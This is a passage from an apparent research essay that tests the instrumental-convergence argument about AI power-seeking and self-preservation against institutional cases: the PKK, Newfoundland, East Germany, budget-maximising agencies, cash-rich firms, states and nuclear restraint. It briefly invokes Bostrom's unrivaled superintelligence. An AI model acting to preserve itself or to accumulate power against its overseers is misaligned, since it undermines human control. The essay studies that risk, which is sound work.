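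For the PKK, H is what Kurds could gain through politics once the group has disbanded. This depends heavily on whether the government keeps its side of the bargain, and the PKK can't easily rearm if it doesn't. The PKK therefore has good reason to close in stages and see how the government responds. The government has a similar reason to hold back concessions until the weapons are gone, so progress can be slow even if both want a settlement.

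The leaders' interests would also slow the dissolution. Xinhua reports that the law excludes Öcalan and the senior commanders, so it gives no legal protection to the people who must complete the dissolution. The Kurdish movement is demanding Öcalan's release. One of the commanders, Murat Karayılan, said on 30 November that only Öcalan could lead the process and that the group was ready for an "honourable integration", according to Rastinews' *Karayılan’dan Öcalan vurgusu* (2026). The leaders might behave this way out of concern for either Kurdish rights or their own safety.

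The PKK's decision to dissolve was not entirely free either, since it came after decades of war with a much stronger army and at the request of a leader held prisoner by the other side. But the PKK could have gone on fighting, so its announcement is some evidence that even an armed group will consider closing when it expects to gain more that way. The leadership that says it has dissolved the group is still issuing statements and moving fighters, so it is too early to count this as a completed case.

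### States that gave up self-government

Newfoundland and East Germany both gave up self-government without a war, although the closure test suggests that states should resist dissolution harder than any other institution.

Newfoundland, now part of Canada, was a self-governing British dominion with fewer than 300,000 people. By 1933 the Depression had cut its income so badly that interest on its debts took well over half of government revenue. Its prime minister, Frederick Alderdice, had proposed paying only part of the interest, but Britain objected. A British royal commission then recommended that Newfoundland suspend self-government until it could support itself, in return for British help with the debt. The legislature agreed. Alderdice did not consult the voters first, though he had promised to do so before making such a change.

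From February 1934 a British-appointed governor and six commissioners ran the country. Three of the commissioners, including Alderdice, were Newfoundlanders. In 1948, 52% of voters chose to join Canada rather than restore self-government in its old form, and Newfoundland became a Canadian province the following year.

Newfoundland is probably the strongest of these cases against the self-preservation prediction. Many other governments defaulted in the 1930s and remained independent, so the legislature may have had a workable alternative. If the state's final goals included self-government, giving it up to pay bondholders was a very large sacrifice.

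There are two reasons to be cautious. Newfoundland depended on Britain and Canadian banks for credit, so a default might have hurt it more than it hurt larger countries. Its legislators also believed they were only suspending self-government, and many Newfoundlanders blamed their own politicians for the crisis. If the goal was the people's welfare rather than self-government itself, a few years of outside rule might have seemed the better choice. But politicians made the decision under great financial pressure, and one of them kept a senior post, so it is weak evidence of what the public wanted.

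East Germany's case is easier to explain. Otto Reinhold, a leading theorist of its ruling Communist party, said in August 1989 that a capitalist East Germany would have no reason to exist next to a capitalist West Germany. In terms of the closure test, he was saying that C depended entirely on socialism. Within months mass protests had brought down the party's leadership and opened the Berlin Wall. In the country's first free election, in March 1990, an alliance that promised rapid unification won almost half the vote. On 23 August the new parliament voted by 294 to 62 to join West Germany, and the state ceased to exist on 3 October.

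Hundreds of thousands of people had left East Germany for the West, the economy was failing, and the Soviet Union would no longer use force to hold the country together. The East German parliament could have delayed or bargained for longer, but it probably could not have kept the state going for many years. Its members knew they were abolishing their own institution, though 144 of the 400 moved straight into the West German parliament.

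The citizens gained full rights in a richer democracy, with West German currency and pensions. But a public agency, the Treuhandanstalt, took over thousands of state-owned companies and sold or closed them, and more than half of their roughly four million jobs disappeared. If the state's goal by then was to give its citizens what they wanted, H was still greater than C and the vote fits the prediction. The goal had changed earlier, when voters replaced the people who had wanted a socialist state. Those people had preserved the state for forty years with a wall and Soviet troops, and they lost power before they could decide whether to dissolve it.

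### How common self-dissolution is

Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how often institutions close when they could have carried on. Official records don't help much. The register of charities in England and Wales shows whether a charity merged, stopped operating or ceased to exist, but not whether it had finished its work or run out of money. An American charity that dissolves has to tell the tax authorities who received its assets, but not why it closed. Studies of government agencies have a similar gap.

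Foundations' plans to close are easier to count than their actual closures. In 2009 the Foundation Center, which collected data on American grant-makers, published a survey of family foundations. About 12% planned to close at some point, 63% intended to last for ever, and the rest had not decided. Planning to close is therefore unusual but not extremely rare, although some foundations will change their plans and some that hope to last for ever will close. Foundations are also a special case, because the founder's family often controls both the money and the decision about whether to close.

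The cases that people remember are a poor guide to how often institutions choose to close. Suppose 1,000 campaign groups reach their goals, and 100 of them close while 900 find something else to do. Closing after a victory makes a good story, so reporters write about 20 of the 100 but only 9 of the 900. A reader who counted the stories would conclude that 69% of successful groups close, when the true figure is 10%. Freedom to Marry, Atlantic Philanthropies and the Civil Aeronautics Board are well known partly because closing was unusual.

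Small groups introduce the opposite bias. Residents who organize to stop a new road through their village, win, and never meet again have dissolved their group, but they leave no archive and may never have registered it. If such groups usually disband, self-dissolution could be common among institutions as a whole but rare among those with employees, buildings and an endowment.

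## Do institutions seek ever more money and power?

Few institutions consider closing in any given year, but almost all must decide how much money to ask for. Instrumental convergence predicts that they will seek more resources than their present task requires. Economists and political scientists had theories about this long before Omohundro wrote about AI, and researchers have tested several of them on agencies, companies and states. Some of these theories closely resemble the convergence argument, while others hold that institutions want more because they have rivals and would be content with less if they had none.

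### Niskanen's budget-maximising official

In his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, the economist William Niskanen gave the best-known account of why government agencies grow. He had set out the core of it in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). He assumed that the head of an agency seeks the largest possible budget, provided that it covers the cost of the work the agency has promised. He also assumed that the agency offers all its work for a single sum, which the legislature can only accept or refuse. In the simplest version, the legislature is passive and doesn't find out what the work costs.

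Suppose each library costs a city $10 million a year to run. The first is worth $19 million a year to the city, the second $17 million, and each further one $2 million less than the one before. The city should stop at five, because the fifth is worth $11 million and the sixth only $9 million. Five libraries cost $50 million and are worth $75 million, while ten would cost $100 million and be worth $100 million. If the library department can offer the city ten libraries or none, the city has no reason to refuse, and the department grows to twice the efficient size. All the money goes to running libraries, but the last five cost $50 million and add only $25 million of benefit. In Niskanen's own example, costs rise as the agency expands, so the excess is smaller. His agency produces about 167 units of output where 100 would be efficient.

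Now suppose a library costs only $4 million. The department still stops at ten, because an eleventh would be worth nothing to the city. The ten libraries cost $40 million, but the city would pay up to $100 million for them. Niskanen called the extra money "fat". This is the part of his model closest to the resource-acquisition prediction, because the department gets more than its task requires. Weimer (2013) explains in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* that Niskanen later made this money central to the model. Civil servants can't take it home as salary, so they use it to make their jobs easier, and they hide it so that the legislature won't cut their next budget.

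Niskanen listed many reasons officials want large budgets: salary, perks, reputation, power, patronage, an easier agency to manage and more freedom to make changes. He contended that all of these increase with the budget, and thought the model would work even for officials who cared little about pay and a great deal about the public interest. This is a convergence argument, because a bigger budget helps officials with many different goals. An official who wants a grand office and one who wants as many libraries as possible would both ask for the same ten libraries, so the request doesn't show whether it comes from the staff's interests or the department's mission. But a department whose mission is to make the city better off should stop at five libraries.

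This explanation of growth does not involve rivalry. Niskanen thought competition would restrain agencies, because a legislature that could buy the same service from another agency would not have to accept an all-or-nothing offer. He recommended creating more agencies with overlapping duties.

### What the tests found

A legislature is rarely as passive as the one in the library example. If the city council learned what libraries cost, it could offer $50 million for five and refuse to consider ten. In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe worked through the possible bargains between an agency and a legislature and found that officials who want the largest possible budget don't necessarily produce too much. So an agency can be the right size even if its head is greedy, and one that is too large may be that size because legislators wanted it to be.

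*Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (McGuire, 1981) derived two predictions from the model, and the research on government activity available at the time supported neither. The first was that demand for public services should appear elastic, meaning that the quantity a government buys changes by a larger percentage than the price does. The second concerned how agencies' demand for workers responds to wages.

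Ten years later, *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion 1991) collected studies of officials' votes and political attitudes, public sector unions, budget cuts and governments outside the United States. Weimer refers readers to the collection for the first two decades of tests and calls the evidence "mixed". One chapter, Kiewiet's *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, cites a 1977 estimate that rising public demand accounted for only about half of the growth of the public sector. Pressure from officials could explain some of the rest, but so could anything else the estimate omitted, such as lobbying by companies that sell to the government.

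Agencies usually ask for bigger budgets than they have. The political scientist Ira Sharkansky studied budget requests in 19 American states in the 1960s and found that the agencies that asked for the largest increases had their requests cut the most but still grew fastest. This is some of the better evidence for the prediction, though officials also have a reason to inflate requests when they want only what their agency needs. If the budget office cuts every request by a tenth, an agency that needs $90 million has to ask for $100 million.

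Senior officials do not seem to want more government spending in general. *The Budget‐Minimizing Bureaucrat* (Dolan, 2002) used a 1996 survey to compare the spending preferences of senior American federal executives with those of the public. According to Government Executive (2002), the executives favoured more spending than the public did on only two of fifteen programmes, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, the state pension system, 47% of the public wanted an increase but fewer than 10% of the executives did. The survey doesn't rule out that executives wanted to cut other agencies' budgets while protecting their own.

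### Does a growing agency pay better?

If staff benefit from an agency's growth, one would expect their pay to rise with it. *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (Johnson and Libecap, 1989) looked for this effect among American federal office workers and found no significant positive relationship. *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (Johnson and Libecap, 1994) explains that they compared 45 agencies that had grown at different rates, using a sample of 15,000 employees in 1980 and in 1985. Only one of their many tests found a statistically significant effect, which implied that doubling an agency's size would raise salaries by just 4.4%. That effect was no longer significant when the Department of Defense was excluded.

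The reason seems to be civil service rules. A national pay scale covers most of these workers, raises usually apply to everyone on it, and promotion depends heavily on seniority. Johnson and Libecap also found that between 1949 and 1990, state and local employment grew by 292% and federal employment by only 63%, but average federal pay stayed between 22% and 39% higher than state and local pay. They attribute this advantage mainly to lobbying by federal unions.

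Federal workers also seem to make little effort to vote for bigger government. In the 1984 and 1986 elections, they were no more likely to vote than similar private-sector workers, although state and local employees were more likely to vote. In an earlier Michigan survey, state employees, like other voters, wanted state spending to fall.

So ordinary staff have little financial reason to want their agency to grow, which weakens the simplest version of the staff explanation. The results are less informative about agency heads, who negotiate the budgets and may want influence more than pay.

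### Officials who would rather have better work

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that even senior officials have little to gain from most budget increases. A pensions ministry may spend tens of billions of pounds, but nearly all of it goes straight to pensioners. If pensions rise by 10%, the officials get no more staff, status or freedom. Winning a larger budget also takes effort, and the official who makes the effort shares the benefit with colleagues who did not.

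Dunleavy thought that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budget. In his "bureau-shaping" model, they would rather advise ministers on policy from a small, prestigious office than manage thousands of clerks. They will therefore accept a smaller budget if they can pass the routine work to another body. This is consistent with the idea that agents seek whatever helps with their goals, but it means that a large budget helps with fewer goals than Niskanen believed.

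Britain seemed a good example. From 1988 the government moved much of the civil service's routine work, such as paying benefits, into separate units called Next Steps agencies. Marsh, Smith and Richards tested Dunleavy's explanation by interviewing 77 serving and retired senior officials from four departments (*Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, 2000). If he was right, the officials would have preferred policy work, encouraged the reform and ended up with less management to do.

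The interviews contradicted much of this. Some officials preferred policy work, some preferred management and some liked a mixture. The push for reform came from politicians, above all the prime minister. The civil servant who ran the programme recalled that his colleagues received the plan "with what I can only describe as a dull thud". Over 80% of interviewees thought the most senior officials now did more management, and none thought they did more policy work. Senior staff at the Home Office, the interior ministry, disliked the plan to make the prison service an agency, partly because they might no longer be able to work in the prison service.

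Officials may misremember their motives or describe them flatteringly, and Marsh and colleagues did not choose their interviewees to represent the whole senior civil service. But the interviews suggest that departments gave up so much with little organised resistance because many officials believed they should carry out elected ministers' decisions, even when they disagreed. As with Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank, another value stopped them from pursuing something that might have been useful. Some agencies have gone further and refused new tasks that would have brought them money.

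### Companies with cash to spare

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen argued that having too much money can be a problem for a company. He defined free cash flow as the cash left over after a company has funded every project expected to return more than investors could earn elsewhere.

Suppose a company has $100 million in cash but good projects for only $40 million of it. The other $60 million is free cash flow, and the managers should return it to the shareholders. If they spend it on a factory worth $45 million instead, the shareholders lose $15 million but the managers run a larger company. Jensen thought managers would often choose the factory because growth gives them more power and tends to raise their pay. Keeping the cash also lets them avoid asking investors for money later and justifying their plans. He recommended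 that such companies take on debt, because managers can't easily skip interest payments.

His main example was the oil industry. After oil prices soared in the 1970s, the big companies had far more cash than they could profitably spend on drilling. Many kept exploring anyway, and some bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the owner of a department store chain, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment.

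*Over-investment of Free Cash Flow* (2006), by the accounting researcher Scott Richardson, tested the theory on a large sample of American companies between 1988 and 2002. Richardson estimated a normal level of investment for each company and year from its growth prospects, size, age, debt, cash, recent share returns and previous investment, and counted anything above that level as overinvestment. The companies with the most free cash flow overinvested the most. On average, companies with free cash flow overinvested about 20 cents of each spare dollar, and less if they had activist shareholders.

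Richardson could not observe a company's opportunities directly, and a company that has just invented a successful product may have both plenty of cash and good reasons to invest more than he estimated. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer avoided this problem in *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (1994) by studying eleven companies that received large sums from lawsuits. The money had nothing to do with how good their current projects were. Managers mostly kept it in the company instead of paying it out, and many of the acquisitions they made with it failed. Eleven companies is a very small sample, but the two studies have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion.

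This is good evidence that companies acquire more than they need, but it doesn't support the mission form of the convergence argument. If a company's final goal is profit for its owners, the argument predicts that it will spend the $40 million and pay out the rest, unless it expects to need the money later. The managers who build the factory instead are pursuing growth at the mission's expense.

Holding spare cash is closer to what the argument predicts, because cash is useful for almost any plan. Richardson found that companies kept about 41% of their free cash flow as cash or securities. Bates, Kahle and Stulz, in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?* (2009), found that the average American industrial company held about 10% of its assets in cash in 1980 and 23% in 2006. The main reasons seem to be that companies' incomes had become less predictable and that they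 did more research, which is hard to stop and restart. The paper found little sign that managers were hoarding cash at the owners' expense. Such a reserve exceeds what the company needs today but serves its goals over time.

### Reducing dependence on others

An organisation can also become more powerful without becoming richer, by relying less on others. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed this idea into resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). A carmaker that buys all its batteries from one supplier is in trouble if the supplier raises its prices, has a strike or sells the batteries to someone else. The dependence is greater if batteries are essential, the supplier can freely decide who gets them, and nobody else sells them. The theory predicts that the carmaker will try to reduce the risk, for example by buying the supplier, forming a joint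 venture with it, making its own batteries or giving one of the supplier's directors a seat on its board.

*Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (Drees and Heugens, 2013) combined 157 tests of the theory. It found that organisations respond to dependence by making arrangements such as buying a supplier, and that those that do tend to become more autonomous and more widely accepted as legitimate. A meta-analysis is better evidence than any single study of whether a relationship exists. It is weaker evidence about causes, because a company may buy a supplier for several reasons at once.

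This theory is perhaps the closest match here to the convergence argument. A carmaker with a secure supply of batteries can carry out a wider range of plans, which is what Turner and colleagues meant by power. It has reason to worry about an unreliable supplier even without competitors, and more reason if a competitor might buy the supplier first. The theory does not predict unlimited growth, however, because a carmaker's need for batteries gives it no reason to buy a hotel chain. Many of the arrangements also reduce the carmaker's independence, since a supplier's director on its board can object to its plans.

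### Mearsheimer and Waltz on states

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that powerful states try to gain as much power as they can. He began with five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states to protect them from one another.
2. Great powers always have some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain that another will not attack it.
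4. Survival is the most important goal of a great power.
5. Great powers think strategically about how to survive.

Mearsheimer thought these assumptions together imply aggression, though no single one does. A state that might be attacked, can't be sure by whom, and can't call for help has to protect itself. Because it doesn't know how much power will be enough in twenty years, its safest course is to become much stronger than every other state. A state that wants only to be safe will therefore look for chances to weaken its rivals. Mearsheimer thought a state's best realistic outcome was to dominate its own region, since oceans make it too hard to conquer the rest of the world.

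The fourth assumption is itself a convergence claim. Mearsheimer puts survival first because a conquered state can no longer pursue its other aims. Kenneth Waltz made much the same argument in his influential *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He wrote that beyond survival the aims of states may be "endlessly varied", but that they need to survive to achieve any of them, unless their aim is to disappear. East Germany was a rare exception, since its parliament voted in 1990 to join West Germany.

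The step from survival to maximum power depends on rivals. Omohundro's chess robot would want more computing power even if it were alone in the world, because its chess would improve, but a state alone in the world would have no use for an army. A state's safety depends on its strength relative to others. If two neighbours have 100 tanks each and both buy 50 more, neither is safer. The convergence argument can explain why a state would want wealth or oil in any circumstances, but explaining why it would want to be stronger than its neighbours requires Mearsheimer's assumptions.

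Waltz shared most of those assumptions but concluded that states want enough power to be secure, and that too much can be as dangerous as too little. Suppose three neighbouring states have ten army divisions each. If one raises its army to fifteen, it can outfight either of the others alone. But if the other two respond by forming an alliance, it faces twenty divisions and was probably safer with ten. A sensible state will foresee this and stop earlier, as Bostrom thought agents with equally powerful rivals might.

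Mearsheimer replied that threatened states often fail to unite, since each would rather let another do the fighting. He pointed out that the attacker won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, or about 60%. States choose which wars to start, though, so the figure doesn't show that a typical state would gain by attacking. He also accepted that states calculate, and will wait when they expect to lose more than they gain by expanding. This makes his theory hard to test, because a state that stays within its borders may be content or may only be waiting.

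### Do states unite against the strongest?

The disagreement depends partly on how often states form alliances against the strongest one, which political scientists call balancing. Jack Levy and William Thompson examined five centuries of great-power alliances in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010). In Europe, great powers often allied against the leading land power, as they did against Louis XIV and Napoleon, but were much less likely to ally against the leading sea power, such as Britain in the nineteenth century. When power at sea became more concentrated, opposing alliances became fewer and smaller, and states more often allied with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers mostly want access to markets and threaten other great powers' territory less.

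Europe may also be unusual. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) reported eight case studies of other systems of states, covering more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards balance. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin had conquered its six main rivals one after another by 221 BC, partly because they failed to hold an alliance together.

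These results support Waltz for European land powers and Mearsheimer's doubts about balancing elsewhere. They concern how much states suffer for seeking power, not how many states seek it. Selection makes the number harder to judge. Someone who looked only at the one Chinese state left in 221 BC might conclude that all seven had set out to conquer the others, but the other six lost, and some of them may have wanted only to be left alone.

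American history provides a more direct test of whether states take the power available to them. In *From Wealth to Power* (1998), Fareed Zakaria found that the United States passed up most of its chances to expand abroad in the quarter-century after the Civil War, although it was quickly becoming one of the richest countries in the world. Presidents and secretaries of state often wanted to expand, but they needed Congress to approve the treaties and the money, and it refused. The country began taking more of its chances in the 1890s, after the federal government had grown and presidents had gained more control over it.

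The end of the Cold War helps distinguish rivalry from a general desire for power as a cause of military spending. If rivalry is the cause, spending should fall when the main rival disappears. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and American military spending fell from about 6% of national income in the mid-1980s to about 3% by 2000. But the United States still spent more than the next several countries combined, and it encouraged NATO to take in new members in eastern Europe. Rivalry seems to explain much of the earlier spending but not all of what remained. Some of this may have been insurance against future rivals, as Mearsheimer would expect, and some may have served other aims, such as protecting allies and trade. Since 1945, some states have given up nuclear weapons, and conquest has become much rarer.

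## Institutions that limited their own resources or power

A case counts as a voluntary limit only if the institution's leaders knew they could have gained more money or power and declined it. A country that lacks nuclear weapons because it can't make them isn't limiting itself. A foundation that spends its whole endowment doesn't count either, because it is using its money rather than refusing it.

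The reason for a limit matters as much as the limit. A company may turn down money it couldn't invest well, and a state may stay within its borders because its neighbours would fight back. Both would lose their reason to hold back if more power became easy to gain and nobody could resist them.

### Agencies that turned down work

In his book *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson described several American agencies that tried to avoid growing. The policy consultant davekasten lists some of them in a review. The Department of Agriculture tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget. The FBI didn't want money for narcotics investigations because it saw no way to "solve" drug trafficking as it could a kidnapping. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in exchange for less Pentagon oversight.

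All of them knew about the money and preferred to do without it, so they voluntarily limited their own resources, or at least tried to. Some attempts failed. The Department of Agriculture had to keep food stamps, and the FBI had to take on drug cases in 1982. But Niskanen's budget-maximising official would have welcomed all of this money.

It is less clear that the agencies were giving up power. Wilson had argued in an earlier book, quoted in The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co*, that public executives want autonomy more than large budgets, new powers or extra staff. By autonomy he meant the ability to act independently of the groups with authority over the agency. Autonomy can be as useful as money for many goals, so it is also power in Turner and colleagues' sense. For example, if the Pentagon offers a military service $100 million but decides how to spend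 $40 million of it, the service controls only $60 million and would do better with $80 million and no conditions.

The FBI's reluctance makes sense for a similar reason. Wilson thought an agency gains autonomy by building enough goodwill and prestige to discourage attacks on it. Taking on a task it can't complete puts that goodwill at risk.

The Social Security Administration's experience suggests that such fears were reasonable. Its staff were proud of paying pensions on time and had cheered when longer opening hours let them serve more people. Then Congress put the agency in charge of disability benefits, which meant judging whether each applicant was disabled. The agency missed deadlines, morale collapsed and it fought constantly with Congress. The agency took on the work, so this isn't an example of a voluntary limit, but it shows how growth can harm an institution.

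Davekasten instead concludes from the book that bureaucracies don't want to accumulate power at all and would rather keep doing what they already do. We could test the two readings by offering an agency a new kind of work with complete freedom in how to do it. The agency should accept if it wants autonomy and refuse if it is attached to its existing work. By refusing, it would be protecting its goals, which the convergence argument also predicts. Either way, these examples are a bigger problem for Niskanen than for Bostrom. Wilson chose them to illustrate his argument, so we can't use them to estimate how often agencies refuse money.

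### Funds that refuse investors' money

A mutual fund pools many people's money and invests it. The firm that runs the fund usually charges a percentage of its assets, so the firm earns more as the fund grows. Yet some firms stop accepting money from new investors, as Fidelity did with its huge Magellan fund in 1997. They usually say that the fund would otherwise become too large to manage well.

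A fund's returns can fall as it grows because good investments are limited. A manager with $10 million can buy shares in a small company without affecting the price. If she has $1 billion, her own buying pushes the price up before she has finished, or she has to put money into her fiftieth-best idea as well as her best. Suppose her fund beats the market by 5 percentage points a year when it has $1 billion, and by one point less for each additional billion.

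| Size of fund | Return above the market | Yearly gain above the market | Yearly fee at 1% of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | $50 million | $10 million |
| $2 billion | 4% | $80 million | $20 million |
| $3 billion | 3% | $90 million | $30 million |
| $4 billion | 2% | $80 million | $40 million |
| $5 billion | 1% | $50 million | $50 million |

The fund's gain is largest at $3 billion. A fourth billion reduces the gain by $10 million but raises the firm's fee by the same amount, and at $5 billion the fee equals the entire gain. If the firm stops at $3 billion instead of $5 billion, it gives up $20 million a year in fees for its investors' benefit. But if it charges 20% of the gain instead, it earns $18 million at $3 billion and only $10 million at $5 billion, so it would turn money away out of self-interest.

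Restricting new money may also help a fund grow later. In Kadiyala and Rau's model, returns fall as a fund gets bigger, and it is best to restrict new money after very good performance. Existing investors then withdraw more than they add, so the fund shrinks, and skilled managers can earn higher returns again and reopen it. The longer the fund was closed to new investors, the more money it attracts after reopening. Magellan reopened in 2008, after it had shrunk considerably.

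Closing a mutual fund to new investors doesn't seem to protect its performance. *Performance of Mutual Funds Before and After Closing to New Investors* (1997) found that funds that closed did better than similar funds in the three years before closing, but no better in the three years after. Covachev (2023) found that the performance of closed funds fell back towards the average as strongly as that of a comparison group that stayed open. The likely reason is that many funds close after a run of good luck, which doesn't last. The managers may still have meant to protect performance, and the firms did give up fees, so the closures count as voluntary limits even if they achieved little.

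Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, stopped taking new outside investors in its Medallion fund in 1993. It later returned the outsiders' money, and has paid out profits to keep the fund from growing too large. The firm's employees own almost all of Medallion, so they would earn lower returns if it had more money than its best ideas could use. But in 2005 Renaissance opened another fund to outsiders, using a different strategy that it thought could handle as much as $100 billion. The firm was still seeking money it could use, even though it had limited Medallion to protect returns.

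### States that could build nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because they could help a state survive and get its way on many other things. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that were able to build them between 1939 and 2012, of which only ten did. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) gives nearly the same figures, 32 and ten, and counts a country as capable if it has a working plant to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

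Some earlier counts were much higher. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) criticises estimates of 34 nuclear-capable states in 1982 and 48 in 1992. These estimates relied on indirect signs, such as whether a country produced steel, made cars or had run a research reactor for three years. A later dataset of the same type rated Trinidad and Tobago as closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later. Such measures leave out the hardest step, obtaining enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

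About two in three of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not, but many of them had little choice. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to give up their weapons programmes in the 1970s. Others, such as Japan and West Germany, could rely on American nuclear weapons instead of building their own. The Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* says that American promises to defend allies have been vital in stopping them from seeking nuclear weapons.

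A country can also get some of the deterrent benefit of a bomb without finishing one. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that countries able to build nuclear weapons are less likely to become targets in military disputes. If this is right, a government that builds an enrichment plant and stops there forgoes less power than it seems to.

Sweden is one of the better examples of a voluntary limit. It was neutral, had no formal American guarantee and did serious research on a nuclear bomb in the 1950s and 1960s before giving it up. A 1977 study that Sagan describes listed it among nine countries that had the necessary material and could have built a weapon within a year. But Swedish leaders had reason to expect American help in a war with the Soviet Union, and some feared that a bomb would make their country a target.

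Recent events give some idea of how much of this restraint depended on outside protection. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, reports that there were still nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026, with about 12,187 warheads. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February. As doubts about American protection grew, several European countries, including Germany, showed interest in sharing French or British nuclear weapons. A SIPRI researcher told DW that Finland and Sweden, which used to campaign for disarmament, have drastically changed their nuclear policies since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and their own entry into NATO.

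These countries have looked for another protector and have not started to build nuclear bombs. Either a norm against building them or fear of the consequences could explain this. But if the norm were the main reason, doubts about American protection should have mattered less. The Belfer Center task force thought that, apart from Iran, the countries most likely to seek a bomb in the near future were American allies or partners.

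Iran's case suggests that threats can stop working once someone has carried them out. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear programme in June 2025 and went to war with it in 2026. Iran may still fear another attack, but it can no longer avoid these by holding back. In November 2026 its parliament was debating whether to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November, *Fars* (2026), in the Russian parliamentary newspaper Парламентская газета, reported a senior member as saying that parliament would quickly pass a law to leave if the country's leaders decided to.

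### Why South Africa dismantled its bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. (Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet weapons they had inherited.) According to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, South Africa had six finished bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990. He did not tell parliament about them until March 1993.

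The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Hiroshima and the World* reports that F. W. de Klerk's government said South Africa's nuclear bombs had lost their purpose. The Soviet threat had disappeared, and 50,000 Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola under an agreement that also made Namibia independent. De Klerk had decided to negotiate with the black majority, and thought a settlement would make South Africans safer than nuclear weapons could. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* adds that he had always doubted whether the weapons made sense.

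Babbage argues in *White Elephants* that South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons mainly to "tie the hands" of a future government led by the African National Congress (ANC), Nelson Mandela's party. De Klerk denied this motive, but The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* casts doubt on whether all his security officials shared his reasoning.

By de Klerk's account, the government limited its own power voluntarily but gave up little, because the weapons no longer protected the country from anyone. Babbage's account implies that it was mainly limiting its successor's power. The outgoing government expected to lose office within a few years, so it lost little by destroying weapons it would soon have had to hand over. Like the Norwegian municipalities that spent their savings before a merger, it was keeping resources from a successor with different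 aims, which the convergence argument can explain as goal preservation.

South Africa also kept highly enriched uranium, the hardest ingredient of a bomb to make. According to Sagan, it still had between 450 and 600 kilograms under international inspection in 2002. NTI estimates that each bomb had used 50 to 60 kilograms, so this was enough for at least seven more. A later government could have tried to rebuild the arsenal, although inspectors would probably have noticed. The ANC showed little interest in doing so. This is better evidence of restraint than de Klerk's decision, because Babbage's explanation can't apply to the ANC.

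### Costa Rica without an army

Costa Rica abolished its army in December 1948 under a temporary government led by José Figueres, whose volunteers had just won a short civil war. A new constitution banned a permanent army the following year. Costa Rica could have kept its army, as its neighbours did, so its decision meets the definition more clearly than most of the nuclear cases.

Figueres also stood to gain from abolishing the army. It had served the government he defeated, and soldiers often overthrew presidents in Central America at the time. Without an army, the state had less power over its neighbours, but its civilian leaders were safer from being overthrown. If those leaders mainly feared a coup, keeping even an inexpensive army could have made them weaker.

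Costa Rica also had some protection against foreign enemies after it abolished its army. A treaty under which countries in the Americas agreed to defend one another came into force two days after the abolition. Exiles attacked from Nicaragua that month and again in 1955, and the Organization of American States intervened both times. In 1955 the United States also sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. The constitution lets the government raise forces for national defence, so the ban can be lifted in an emergency.

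Costa Rica's continued choice to go without an army is more impressive than its original decision to abolish it in 1948. The country is much richer now and could easily afford one. It stayed without one even in the 1980s, during the civil wars in Nicaragua and El Salvador. By then the ban had become a source of national pride, and Costa Ricans celebrate its anniversary. Confidence in American protection may explain some of this, but not all of it, because most of America's other allies have armies.

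### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test, which Fair Observer's *Which Countries Are on the Brink of Going Nuclear* dates to 1949. This is one of the few periods when a state came anywhere near the position of Bostrom's unrivaled superintelligence, so its behavior then is of special interest.

After the Second World War, the United States could have threatened to attack the Soviet Union unless it gave up its nuclear programme. Some people, including for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted the United States to do this, but it did not. It also reduced its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, largely because soldiers and their families wanted them home. Once they had won the war, most Americans saw little use for a huge army.

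But the United States did try to keep its nuclear monopoly. In 1946 Congress stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. The same year, American diplomats proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet government rejected the plan, under which it would have had to accept inspections first while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working.

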